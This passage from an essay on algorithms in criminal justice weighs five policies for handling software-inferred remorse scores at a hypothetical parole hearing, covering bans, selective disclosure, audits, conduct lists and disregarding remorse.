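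*The Compassionate Computer Algorithms, Sentencing, and Mercy* makes a preliminary attempt to include mercy in automated sentencing, which suggests that a computer could do some of what people call mercy. An algorithm could apply a rule that shortens sentences for people who are dying, but it is harder to see how it could forgive anyone. Therefore, even if the machine were perfect, the objection would still be an argument against replacing the people at a hearing, though not against giving them information.

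### Five policies for one parole applicant

Imagine a prisoner called Ray who has served 15 years of a life sentence for stabbing a man outside a pub. He has sent part of his prison wages to the man's mother every month for eight years and completed a course on alcohol. His assessed risk is low. He speaks in a flat voice and reads his apology from a sheet of paper. He is remorseful, but the parole board can't know that, and a program scores his remorse at three out of ten.

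**A ban on the inference** would forbid officials to use software to infer remorse, so the board would never see the three. This would protect Ray from the program's mistake, but board members could still take his flat voice for indifference. The ban would have to cover text as well as faces and voices, and chatbots as well as specialised products. Otherwise a board member could paste the transcript into a chatbot before the decision. A ban is the clearest way to protect mental privacy, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how accurate the software must be. It could also keep a useful program out of the courts later, but legislators could reconsider if researchers found a convincing way to test one.

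**The board could be shown high scores but never low ones**, so nobody would tell it about Ray's score of three. But the board would notice that he had no score, and if the program assessed everyone, a missing score would mean a low one. Randomly hiding some high scores would only partly solve this. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants score highly and the program hides half of those scores. Of the 750 applicants without a visible score, 250 scored highly, so the board could infer that Ray had a one-in-three chance of being among them, compared with one in two for applicants in general. He would also suffer if the board came to expect a high score from anyone it released. And the program would reward a remorseless prisoner who had learned how to score highly.

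Software could audit the parole board for inconsistency across thousands of past hearings without advising it about Ray. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2024) used an algorithm to evaluate a major parole institution, and they point out that boards can refuse parole to low-risk prisoners whom they could safely release. An audit might find that Ray's board often refuses people with flat voices whose records resemble those of people it releases. That finding would not help Ray at today's hearing, but it could give him grounds for a new one.

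The auditors could discover that two panels treat similar people differently without knowing who was truly remorseful. Remorse scores could mislead them, though. If the program gave Black prisoners lower scores for equally remorseful words, a board that refused those prisoners more often would appear to be responding to a real difference in remorse. A safer test would be to show two panels the same recorded hearing and compare their decisions, which doesn't require software to judge anyone's feelings.

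Software could list Ray's conduct for the board without scoring his feelings. It would search his file for his 96 payments, his alcohol course and any disciplinary findings, and link each to its record. Ray could correct errors before the hearing. Such a list is probably his best chance of a fair decision, because eight years of payments are better evidence than the way he reads aloud. The board would still have to decide what the entries meant, and it might mistakenly treat a short list as a low score. The list should therefore also record what prisoners had no opportunity to do. A prisoner without a paid job could not have sent money to anyone, and an innocent one might have had no reason to. The software could also miss something, so officials would need to check its work.

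The board could consider Ray's risk and relevant conduct but not whether he was sorry. Neither his flat voice nor his score should then matter, and an innocent prisoner would no longer lose credit for being unable to show remorse. Sentencing courts could adopt the same rule, as Bagaric and Amarasekara recommended. This would disadvantage people who are truly sorry but have little else in their favour. The rule might also be hard to follow. Bandes doubts that decision-makers can ignore remorse completely and would give them better guidance instead. A board told to disregard remorse might still dislike Ray's manner and describe that dislike as a concern about risk.

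Even if the board no longer considered remorse in its decision, Ray could still meet the dead man's mother and apologise, if she wanted to hear from him. The board would not need to know what either of them said.
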